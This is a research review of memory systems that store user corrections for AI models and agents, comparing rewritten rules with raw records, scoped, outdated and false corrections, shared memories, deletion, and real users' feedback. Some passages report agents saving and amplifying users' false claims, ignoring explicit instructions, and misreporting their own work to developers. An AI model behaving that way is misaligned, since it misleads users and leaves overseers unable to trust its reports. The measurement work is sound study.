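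One experiment used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. GPT-5.4 then updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote notes from all the puzzles at once, it solved every one, so the decline came from repeated rewriting, not from bad source material.

If researchers select puzzles that a model happened to solve, its accuracy is likely to fall somewhat by chance when they test it again. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test ten times on a wider set of 33 solvable puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting the notes, a drop that is hard to attribute to the choice of puzzles.

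They also gave coding agents full control over their own notes for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% with no memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Whether memory appeared to help or hurt these two models therefore depended on when they were tested. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of four models to finish above its starting point, at 48% against 40%.

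Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of bad notes. The model groups problems that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits a rule too closely to a narrow set of examples. Garg and colleagues also found dropped conditions in MemFail.

Raw records avoid these errors and often worked about as well as distilled notes. On a set of app-based tasks, for example, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% with no memory and 73% with all its past records in the prompt. Three methods that distilled the records scored 65 to 68%, though one reached 76% when it had access to the correct solutions. Agents that could choose between keeping records and rewriting them mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite them.

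Other studies favour rules over raw records, particularly when the new task differs from the old one. In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026), raw records raised the success rate only from 52.2% to 53.4%, and distilled insights raised it further. The researchers suspect that details such as file paths interfered. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent copied commands from another project's record and caused errors, whereas a general note to start by inspecting the relevant code led to a working solution.

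*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* conjectures that rules suit repetitive work and verbatim records suit varied work. These results give that mixed support. Zhang and colleagues found that notes got worse faster when each update covered several kinds of task, which fits the conjecture. But the software studies suggest that a verbatim record can be the worse choice when the work changes.

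A user's correction is also much shorter than an agent's record, which may run to thousands of words of commands and output. A correction such as "Don't remind me unless I ask" needs little compression, so a system can keep the original sentence and also write a rule from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents, in which the system keeps the records, writes guidance from them for the current task and then discards the guidance, so that a bad summary doesn't become the source for the next one.

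### Checking a rule before using it

MIRA, the system for correcting database queries, combines distilled rules with a strict gate. Its corrections are pairs of wrong and confirmed queries rather than users' remarks. Liu and colleagues first have GPT-5 repair the wrong query until it returns the same result as the confirmed one. The system then undoes one group of changes at a time and uses facts from the database to judge whether that group was needed to meet the request. Each necessary repair becomes a separate rule that describes when it applies and what to check in the database.

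For a new query, the system looks for rules that match either the question's wording or the query's structure. It uses a rule only if the question calls for it and the query contains the error the rule corrects. If the rewritten query doesn't run, the system keeps the original.

Liu and colleagues tested this on queries from three existing generators. Of the 1,785 test queries, 655 were wrong at first and 1,130 were right:

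| Method | Wrong queries fixed | Right queries broken | Net gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 261 | 18 | 13.6 |
| MAGIC | 247 | 80 | 9.4 |
| SHARE | 228 | 117 | 6.2 |
| TK-Boost (adapted) | 239 | 178 | 3.4 |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 | 62 | 2.9 |

MAGIC, which summarises past errors into general guidelines, fixed almost as many queries as MIRA. MIRA's lead comes mostly from breaking fewer correct queries, 1.6% compared with MAGIC's 7.1%. TK-Boost also fixed nearly as many, but it broke three correct queries for every four incorrect ones it fixed.

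Liu and colleagues also tested the system on a subset of 371 queries with parts of it removed. The full version fixed 42 answers and broke 3. A version that stored each past correction whole fixed 29 and broke 10. A version that split corrections into separate rules but skipped the database check fixed 40 and broke 14. Splitting corrections therefore mainly increased the number of fixes, and the check prevented most of the breakage.

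Each correction seems to have helped a great deal. Each of the six test settings had about 100 training queries. If the training queries were wrong as often as the test queries, each memory came from about 37 corrections, and each correction added nearly 0.4 points. However, the researchers report no test of GPT-5 checking the queries against the database without any memory. Every successful repair drew on at least one stored rule, but GPT-5 might have made some of these repairs without the rules, especially as it was correcting other systems' work.

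A program can check whether a query returns duplicate customers, but it can't check most of what users say, such as that they want a short answer today.

### Feedback that doesn't come from a user

Many recent studies of "learning from feedback" involve no user, not even a simulated one. The feedback may be an automatic verdict or the model's own reflection, and neither necessarily contains what a person would say in a correction.

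*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) gave models feedback only on whether each answer was right or wrong, and left feedback in words to future work. One method, adapted from MemPrompt, stored all past answers, labelled right or wrong. Another stored only the right answers, as examples to imitate. On 1,764 medical cases, the models of the time scored 52.9% without memory, 54.0% with all the labelled answers and 70.6% with only the right ones.

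Storing mistakes may still be useful despite this result. There were 49 possible diagnoses, so learning that one was wrong left 48. MemPrompt's original users explained what they had meant, which is far more informative. Storing successes also requires users only to say whether an answer was right. The method stored about 1,245 right answers, for an average gain of 0.014 points each.

In *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents were not told whether they had succeeded. They had to learn from their own reflections and from what happened when they acted, on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% without memory. It was then tested with four note-taking or skill-building methods in three kinds of task stream, and 8 of the 12 averages were lower than that. The highest was 50.4%, with A-Mem, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark on which results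 varied widely between runs.

Self-reflection prevents repeated mistakes better than simply retrying does. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, 67.3% of self-reflecting agents' repairs still held through a third encounter with the task, compared with 42.9% for an agent that only retried.

StreamBench reports accuracy over a whole stream, and AgentStream reports the average gain from memory, so neither shows how error changes with the number of corrections. *Learning on the Job* comes closer, because it counts successes at each attempt. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they tested, had agents attempt 97 simulated bank-customer tasks four times each. In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, which is more like an expert's correction than a customer's complaint.

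Over four attempts, Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only with corrections, solved 48 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, compared with about 24 without memory. It had received about 185 corrections by then, so each correction raised its success rate by about 0.13 percentage points on average.

The quality of the notes also mattered. When Mistral Large used the notes that Claude had built up, it succeeded 28.9% of the time, a higher rate than on any attempt with its own notes. Claude also gained from Mistral's notes, though less, with its success rate rising from 24.8% to 31.4%.

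All of these gains came on tasks that at least one of the agents had already attempted. The agents tried every task once before repeating any, so lessons about earlier tasks could have helped with later ones in the first round. But first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without memory, even though the same corrections doubled Claude's success on tasks it had seen before. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't carry over because each banking task depends on its own rule.

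## Experiments on wrong, outdated and misapplied corrections

Most experiments have used corrections that were true and up to date. Even so, TeachMe's stored facts made some right answers wrong, and irrelevant remarks did not help FBNet. Real users also make mistakes, change their minds and give instructions meant for only one occasion. In the coverage model, all three raise H(n), the rate of collateral errors.

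### Corrections that apply too broadly

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models would apply a user's stored preferences only where they suited the message. A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. Each of the ten user profiles in the test held about 150 facts and preferences, including five preferences about matters such as tone, formatting and nickname. The model received the whole profile and had to write to one of 39 formal recipients, such as a tax agent or an insurance agent. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. They accepted bold type for the tax agent, for example, but not humour.

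The researchers also tried adding an instruction to use the preferences that suit the task and leave out the rest. For four of the models, the results were:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
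| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Without the instruction, one loan application addressed to a bank's loan officer opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could repeat every preference when asked, so retrieval didn't cause the problem. Stronger reasoning didn't help either, because when the researchers switched it on in two model families, the models applied more unsuitable preferences as well as more suitable ones.

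The instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, as Yoon and colleagues stress, but Gemini's misuse fell by 74 points and its proper use by less than 4, which is a very good result for a change to the prompt. Real messages will be harder, though, because the researchers left out cases where people might disagree about what is appropriate.

Models also applied memories too broadly in other tests. In *PersistBench* (2026), 18 models had a median failure rate of 53% when they had to keep a memory from one area of life out of another where it didn't belong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that more capable base models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words such as "reunion" and "lively" in the stored preferences shifted the answer towards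 a party.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers written with and without access to memories about the user. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise more aggressively, they preferred the answer without memory in 49.3%. Under the ordinary prompt, memory helped GPT and Claude but hurt Gemini, which fits Gemini's high rate of misuse in the table.

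Those tests concern general preferences. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) used 100 remarks that were closer to corrections, each applying only in some contexts. One asked for code without explanation in reply to specific Python coding questions. It shouldn't change the answer to a similar question to which it doesn't apply, such as one about good C++ libraries for trees.

The researchers scored how much better the answers followed the remark where it applied (at most 1) and how much they changed where it didn't (ideally 0). They tested Mistral 7B, a small and now badly outdated model. With the remark in the prompt and an instruction to use it only where relevant, the scores were 0.68 and 0.50. When the model first reasoned about whether the remark was relevant, the scores fell to 0.40 and 0.25. This halved the unwanted changes, but the model also followed the remark much less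 where it applied.

Their own remedy was to train the model to apply a remark only where it was relevant. GPT-4 generated questions to which the remark applied and others to which it only seemed to apply. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter to change the model's answers to the first group and keep its answers to the second. This gave scores of 0.56 and 0.15, the best balance of any method they tried, but each remark required its own training run and 1,920 examples of answers to leave unchanged.

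### Recording where a correction applies

A cheaper approach is to save the scope along with the correction. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *MindMemOS*, describe a memory system from Huawei that does this after each session. It looks for places where the user corrected the agent and sorts the corrections by how long they should last:

- *Task-temporary* corrections apply only to the current task, as "be brief in this email" would. The system doesn't save them, but it may use them to remove a one-off instruction that it saved by mistake.
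- *Scenario-specific* corrections go into the memory with a statement of when they apply. "Keep emails to clients brief" would be one.
- *Long-term* corrections, such as a lasting preference, go in without such a condition.

In the team's example, a user finds group plans tiring and worries that friends will think her unreliable. The system saves a general preference for relaxed, one-on-one plans. It saves her worry as a rule for one situation: when helping her explain plans to friends, it should present her need for flexibility as a preference. Before the feedback, the model predicted she would accept a board-game afternoon with two or three friends. Afterwards, it correctly chose coffee and a thrift shop with one friend. This is a single question, and the team doesn't claim it shows an average gain.

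*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measures this. Its corrections come from programs that check an agent's work, not from users, and each record has a field for the conditions under which it applies. For example, an agent asked to find people aged "at least 18" might write `age > 18`, which misses anyone who is exactly 18. The stored correction is to use `>=` when the request includes the boundary. A later request for people "strictly above" 18 looks almost the same but needs `>`.

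On these look-alike tasks, which resemble the original task but differ in a detail that matters, 11.8% of the agent's uses of a stored correction did harm. This rose to 34.2% when the researchers removed the conditions for when each correction applies, from both the search and the text shown to the model. On ordinary tasks, it rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that recording the conditions prevents errors, mainly on look-alike tasks.

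The wording of the condition probably matters too. The prompt in COUNTERMEM requires a condition that the system can check and that could be false for a similar-looking task. "When writing a database query" would be useless on that test. Users rarely state a condition in their remarks, so the system often has to guess it. Li and colleagues found that a wrong guess can cause a personal preference to be applied to work tasks.

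### Outdated and conflicting corrections

A correction can also be right when the user gives it and become wrong later. The system can then replace the old version or save the new one beside it. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested how well models perform when both versions are stored.

Each test paired a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact with 1 to 512 one-sentence updates. One update corrected that fact, and any others revised different facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. A score of 0% therefore means the updates never helped, and 100% means they worked as well as correcting the text itself.

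Some methods pasted updates into the prompt. Others injected them into the model's *cache*, the saved internal state from reading the text, which spares the model from reading it again. The table gives results for questions that require combining two facts:

| Method | Updates the model receives | With 1 update | With 512 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste everything | All | 34.1% | 9.0% |
| Paste newest first | All, reordered | 34.1% | 7.8% |
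| Paste by relevance | All, reordered | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Merge, then paste | Newest for each fact | 34.1% | 22.0% |
| Search, then paste | Top-ranked only | 34.1% | 23.5% |
| Inject | All | 33.7% | 1.6% |
| Merge, then inject | Newest for each fact | 33.7% | 6.7% |
| Inject updates processed without the text | All | 3.1% | 3.5% |

Even a single, unambiguous correction worked only a third of the time. With 512 updates, the best method, searching for the relevant ones, still failed on more than three-quarters of the questions. The search ranked the right update first however many updates there were, so better retrieval could hardly have helped, and the weak point was the model's use of the correction. Most of the decline came from competition between revisions, because accuracy fell much less when Shepard replaced the other updates with sentences of the same length that revised nothing.

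Questions about a single fact were easier. The best method scored about 63% with one update and 80% with 32. Further updates made no measurable difference.

The compute each method needs depends mainly on how much text the model has to read. If an update takes 25 tokens, pasting all 512 adds about 13,000 tokens to a 6,000-token text for each question. Retrieving a handful adds perhaps 100 to 200 tokens, and it was also the most accurate method. Injection avoids rereading the text but performed worst with many updates. Correcting the text requires the model to read all 6,000 tokens again once, after which the developer can reuse the saved state until something else changes.

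Correcting a memory at its source takes more work if the memory is a trained, compressed version of the text. Shepard added patient records to such a memory one at a time, in 13 rounds. Training only on each new record took about a fifteenth as much training as starting from scratch, but final accuracy was 37.5%, hardly better than the 35.0% of a memory that was never updated. Mixing in half of the older training material took about half as much training as a full retrain and reached 51.8%. A plain-text feedback memory avoids this retraining because the software can overwrite a line.

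The wording of a single update had a large effect. An update that stated the question it answered worked on about 93% of questions, compared with 44% for the bare new fact and 11% for a labelled value that mentioned no question. This should suit a feedback memory that already stores the question the model got wrong, as MemPrompt does. Showing the model that question along with the correction would be easy to try.

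The same wording also made the model accept false updates. When the update named the question but gave a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer 88% of the time, compared with under 1% without the update. Shepard tested the wording only with one update at a time, so it may help less when several compete.

These figures all come from a small 2024 model. In a brief check, Qwen3-8B was clearly more accurate, but wording had the same effect. Current frontier models would presumably be more accurate still. However, newer models also have difficulty combining facts. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on a set of facts in which later statements contradict earlier ones, and it correctly answered 90% of questions about a single fact but only 19% of those that combined several.

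Their remedy, which they call *dreaming*, cleans up the memory between sessions. A language model looks for conflicts among recent records about the same person or thing and moves the older version to an archive that normal searches ignore. This raised GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.7% to 45.9%, while archiving about a fifth of the records. The researchers hid the records' dates from the answering model throughout, so a system that shows the dates might get some of this benefit without the cleanup.

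One of their examples also shows that, in a real memory, always trusting the newest statement would let any mistaken user overwrite a correct fact. The memory contained two statements about what Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. The earlier one correctly named the manga *Rurouni Kenshin*, and the later one wrongly named the cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*. Because the test counts the later statement as true, the system archived the correct fact and the model's answer changed from true to false. The researchers scored this as a success, in line with the test's rules.

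### False corrections

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) tests what happens when personal assistants save users' mistaken claims. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends "Sentimental Archiving", which means cataloguing and keeping everything. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The assistant had saved the method in the user's profile, so it tells the client to catalogue every item.

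Each of the 1,600 tasks had a first chat of five turns and a later chat with three questions. The assistant could carry information from the first chat to the second only in notes that it chose to write. The researchers tested 16 models in two open-source assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Another model judged whether the later answers agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. The main score, *downstream failure*, averages how often each of these four problems occurred in at least one of the three answers.

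The downstream failure rate was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. Part of this gap could arise because an assistant that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. But the gap was still 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when comparing runs with the same model and assistant. Saved claims also affected other subjects, where the failure rate rose from 17.8% to 43.4%.

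Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. Across the newest models from four developers, the failure rate was still 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

The assistants often made the claim sound more certain when they wrote it down. In 38.8% of runs, they recorded it as a settled preference, fact or procedure, with more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0%, they didn't record that the claim came from the user. Later answers agreed with the claim most often when the assistant had overstated it in the note in this way. This is another reason to keep the user's original words and record who said them.

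What counts as "mistaken" is sometimes debatable in these tasks. Half of them concern social situations from an online advice forum, and the researchers treated the top comment as the right view. An assistant that respects the user's opinion on such questions could be marked as failing.

Mao and colleagues then tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. Some of their results cover all the later questions, and others only those on the same subject as the claim:

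| Remedy | Later questions | Failure in Hermes-Agent | Failure in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 35.3% | 36.5% |
| Mild warning before saving | All | 33.6% | 34.3% |
| Strong instruction not to save | All | 29.3% | 29.9% |
| Two turns of editing the notes | All | 29.9% | 30.9% |
| None | Same subject | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Two turns of taking the claim back in conversation | Same subject | 33.6% | 35.1% |
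| Two turns of editing the notes | Same subject | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Treating every note as unverified | Same subject | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Telling the assistant "I was wrong about that" helped less than asking it to correct or delete the note. This makes sense, because only the notes carry over to the later chat. A user who withdraws a claim may reasonably believe the matter is settled even though the note hasn't changed.

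The reductions could not have been much larger. In Hermes-Agent, MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only 22.8% of runs, and it failed in 30.0% of the runs where it hadn't saved the claim. Removing every false note should therefore lower the overall failure rate from 35.3% to about 30%, which is almost exactly what two turns of editing achieved.

It did so even though about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. The assistant may have reworded these claims or added that the user had withdrawn them, which would be enough to make them harmless. The strong instruction not to save also reduced failure by more than the drop in saved claims explains. It cut the share of runs with a saved claim only to 14.2%, and failure would have been about 33% instead of 29.3% if the remaining notes had done as much harm as before. The remaining notes did state the claim with undue authority less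 often.

Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it's a poor remedy for a feedback memory, which is meant to make the model trust a user's correction over its own first answer. A general warning could weaken true corrections along with false ones. Mao and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much useful personalisation remains after these remedies are applied.

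### Checking a correction before saving it

COUNTERMEM shows how valuable checking corrections can be when a program can test whether they work. After an agent's action fails, a language model proposes up to four small edits. The system tries each edit from a copy of the original situation, and an evaluator scores the result. The evaluator is a set of software tests, a proof checker, a solver or a comparison with the correct database result, depending on the task. An edit qualifies for saving only if it raises the score by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then also considers how much the record repeats or contradicts what is already in the memory.

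Pu and colleagues compared this with saving the proposed edits unchecked, using the model gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, coding, database and logic tasks:

| Version | Gain for a basic agent | Gain for an agent that also writes reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Save edits without checking them | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Check edits on the current task, save nothing | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Check edits and save the ones that work | 18.5 points | 8.2 points |

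Checking the saved advice more than tripled its benefit, but the advice could still hurt performance. When the agent received valid corrections that belonged to other situations, it scored about a point lower than it did without any corrections. On 120 program-verification tasks, even the full system failed 11 that it would otherwise have solved, though it also solved 17 that it would otherwise have failed.

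The choice of which records to discard also mattered. With the same limit on the number of records, the score was 65.3 when the system kept those that had helped most often and brought the largest improvements, 54.2 when it kept the most recent, and 51.7 when it kept records at random. Recency is a useful guide when facts change, but these tasks didn't change, so deleting old corrections removed useful ones.

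Most users' corrections have no such evaluator. A system could check a claim about a drug dose against a reference work, but no test can establish whether someone dislikes long replies. A preference can't really be false the way a factual claim can, but the system can misunderstand it or apply it too widely, so the most useful check on a preference is probably of its scope. The system might ask the user whether a remark about one email applies to all emails, or start with a narrow rule, as Ai suggests.

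Checking corrections when they are saved also can't catch those that become outdated later. MIRA catches some of these because it checks each new query for the relevant error before applying a repair. The two kinds of check would work well together.

### Conflicts between users

So far each memory has belonged to one person. Sharing a memory among users would increase coverage, because one user's correction could prevent the same error for everyone else. But users can want opposite things, even when they ask the same question.

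*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, a system that separates reusable task experience from individual preferences. A lesson about how a database works could then help everyone, while a preference for short replies would affect only the person who stated it. This division seems natural, but it doesn't settle disagreements about facts. If the newest statement always replaces earlier ones, the last person to comment on a fact determines what everyone else is told about it.

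Sharing can also reveal private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which searches of a common memory returned other users' records. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, and so did filtering records by owner before the search results reached the model. A correction can itself disclose something private ("No, I'm allergic to that"), so a shared memory needs the user's consent as well as a working filter. It also needs limits on who can write to it, because a malicious user could plant harmful feedback for others.

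### Deleting a correction

A saved correction can be hard to delete completely, even though it is stored as text outside the model's weights, because a system that rewrites feedback into rules and summaries may hold the same information in many places. In a test reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system generated 967 new records from 2,795 turns of dialogue. Deleting the user's original message leaves those records in place. Copies can also survive in backups and search indexes, and version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

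Information can also survive in the conversation itself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a user's location appears in messages 1 and 2. Even after those two are removed, a reader can work out the location from messages 4 and 8. Ding and colleagues add that the pattern of deletions can also reveal information, and that much of the existing research on making models forget concerns weights, not external memories.

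Linking every rule to the remark it came from would help a system find what else to delete. MindMemOS keeps such links, which can also be used to trace a bad merge. However, it archives outdated records instead of erasing them, so fully removing a remark requires a separate deletion that covers the archive. Links can also miss a detail that a model has copied from one summary into another. Deleting the entire conversation and everything derived from it is more thorough, but also removes any useful corrections it contained.

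## What real users' corrections and deployed products show

Programs and models supplied most of the corrections in the experiments so far. TeachMe, which stores facts for a model to use in its proofs, is a partial exception because Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also had eight of their coworkers teach it.

### Eight people teaching five facts

The researchers picked 31 OpenBookQA questions that depend on five core facts. TeachMe had answered 20 of them wrongly. One failed question per fact went into the lesson, and the other 26 questions became the test. Each person worked through the five lesson questions, looked for the false or missing belief behind each wrong answer and tried to fix it. This took an average of 19 minutes and 13.5 teaching actions, and the slowest person needed 31 minutes. People mostly added information. They told the system to use a new fact in 37% of their actions and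 marked one of its beliefs as false in 12%.

Accuracy on the 26 test questions then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 of the 208 test answers went from wrong to right and 7 went from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by about 3.3 points per corrected question, or 1.2 per teaching action. The simulated user's corrections raised accuracy on the full OpenBookQA test by 0.003 points each, about a thousandth of the real users' gain per corrected question.

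The choice of questions explains most of this difference. The 26 selected questions depend on just five facts, so each fact matters to about a fifth of them. On the full test, a typical fact probably matters to well under 1% of the questions. TeachMe also did unusually badly on the selected questions, so there were more errors to correct.

Coverage was therefore nearly complete by design, but most of the errors remained. Before the lesson, TeachMe got 16 of the 26 questions wrong, or 128 wrong answers across eight users. Teaching fixed only 32% of these and broke 9% of the right answers. With the simulated user's much larger memory, TeachMe had fixed more wrong answers (54%) but also broken more right ones (14%), perhaps because there were more irrelevant facts to retrieve. TeachMe can retrieve irrelevant facts even from a tiny memory, though. One user taught it that animals can use magnetic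 patterns to navigate, which helped it answer a test question about how birds find locations. But TeachMe also retrieved this fact for a question about which animal breathes with gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

The users needed nearly four minutes per corrected question. At that pace, gaining one point on the full OpenBookQA test would take about 21 hours, compared with 11 hours at the faster pace of FBNet's annotators. Ordinary users might well be slower than people who work at an AI institute.

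### How often users correct a model

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback from users who had not been assigned errors to fix. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the collection closer to everyday use, 30 of 34 conversations had feedback in the user's second message. This figure is so high partly because the definition of feedback is broad and includes rephrasing a request or asking for something the reply left out, such as a label on a chart's axis. The conversations were also long, with about six follow-up messages each. Users rarely gave praise.

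Developers also often object to what coding agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. They counted a breakdown only if the developer's own messages showed it, and a second check by a language model removed 46% of the candidates. In command-line sessions, they found about 0.05 breakdowns per user message. Most of those sessions came from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so two studies of overlapping logs differ by a factor of about nine, partly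 because one breakdown can span several messages. To estimate the clarification probability from such logs, one must still first decide what counts as a correction.

A feedback memory needs the user to say in words what went wrong, and many dissatisfied users don't. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 cases from a large Chinese AI assistant, all from sessions in which the user gave explicit negative feedback, such as clicking "dislike". Only 11.5% of the cases contain a complaint in words. In 39.7%, the user tried to recover from the bad reply, but these attempts may not show what a system should save.

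If 11.5% is roughly right for chat, it is close to 0.15, the lowest clarification probability Madaan and colleagues tried with MemPrompt, and far below the 0.5 and 1 they used for lexical questions. In the coverage model, a memory would need over four times as many queries at 0.115 as at 0.5 to reach the same coverage. The true figure could be lower still, because the sample excludes unhappy users who didn't click anything.

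The software also has to detect the correction. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the messages that contained feedback, it found 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A current model would surely do better than that older one. But a product that saves corrections automatically still depends on this step, and experiments that feed each correction straight into the memory skip it.

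### Is real feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues reached a fairly pessimistic conclusion. They had a newer, stronger model rewrite replies that users had criticised, once with the user's feedback and once from the original request alone. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, then compared the two versions. On one of the collections, it preferred the version written with feedback in 48% of cases when shown the feedback, but in only 19% when not shown it.

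*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* attributes results like these to faults in the judging. On 1,000 real cases, showing the model the user's feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In the cases where only the version with feedback resolved the complaint, a judge comparing the two versions still preferred it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

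This seems a good explanation of why feedback can look useless in side-by-side comparisons, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Another model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and a human annotator agreed with it only weakly on the real data (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on artificial errors. A model that can see the complaint also has an obvious advantage on a test of whether its reply addresses that complaint. Both studies revised the reply that the user had criticised, so neither shows that a stored correction would help with a later query.

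In the same work, a model judged whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and found that 47.9% should. The rest was personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of these judgements. A memory shared between users would therefore have to exclude about half of their feedback.

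### What real complaints are about

Factual errors caused only 6.8% of the failures in UXBench Pro. Excessive length and poor formatting together caused 34.7%, and length, misread intent and unfinished tasks together caused 63.8%. These percentages don't reflect how often each failure occurs in ordinary use, because Hong and colleagues balanced the cases across 12 kinds of task and rejected about a third of the candidates as unsuitable. Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice, and a wrong date is harder to notice than an overly long reply.

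Newer models fix some of these failures without any feedback. Seven recent assistants answered the same requests, and a reward model trained on real users' choices judged their replies. It found 55% of the new replies satisfactory when the old reply had contained a factual error, but only 33% when the problem had been length and 32% when it had been formatting. The reward model was least accurate on style, so the gap is less certain than it looks. If it is real, users still have the most to correct in style.

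Demographic details don't replace knowledge of a user's preferences. Hong and colleagues also gave the assistants a coarse profile of each user, including age group, region and level of education. The reward model, which was given the same profile, scored the personalised reply higher in only 45.2% of comparisons. Personalised replies scored higher for users who gave a lot of feedback, but not for the roughly two-thirds of the sample who rarely or never gave any.

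In the coding-agent sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common breakdown was violating an explicit instruction (38% of breakdowns), followed by misreading what the developer wanted (27%), misreporting the agent's own work (23%) and writing faulty code (18%). Some breakdowns fell into more than one category. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, similarly reports that they step in mainly when an agent departs from the task's intent, scope or direction. Of those surveyed, 57% wanted the agent to pause and ask when instructions were ambiguous, which would make some corrections unnecessary.

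Tang and colleagues also had a model assign causes to the breakdowns, with about 72% accuracy. It attributed 36% of them to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to the agent losing earlier context. The 4% may understate how much a memory could fix, because the model read one session at a time and couldn't recognise when the agent had forgotten a rule the developer gave in an earlier session. The 36% is more useful, because storing a rule more reliably won't help much if the agent ignores rules it has just read.

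Simulated users give very different feedback from real users. TeachMe's simulated users commented on every error and talked only about facts, while those in MemoryBench and Gallego's study worked from the grading criteria. Real users often say nothing. When they do complain, it is mostly about length, format and misunderstood requests, and they frequently don't say what they wanted instead. Li and colleagues probably came closest to these conditions, with simulated users who reacted to an assistant without naming their preferences. The best memory system in that experiment gained less than 10 points.

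Hong and colleagues improved their simulator slightly by showing it three remarks that real users had made in similar situations. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the simulator, the similarity between its messages and what the real user went on to write rose from 0.58 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match.

### How coding products keep corrections

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways current coding products carry a correction into later sessions. The developer can write it in a text file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or .cursorrules for Cursor, which both the developer and the agent can edit. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can also extract memories from conversations automatically, which saves effort but gives the developer less control over what the product stores.

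A text file is easy to inspect and correct, at least while it is short, but it doesn't show which rules the agent used for a particular change. This was a problem for 11 of the 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed, all of whom regularly use such agents. As their files grew, the developers rarely read them in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent was following, especially when entries conflicted. Rules can also carry over from one project to another, or keep affecting the agent's work after the developer has dropped them.

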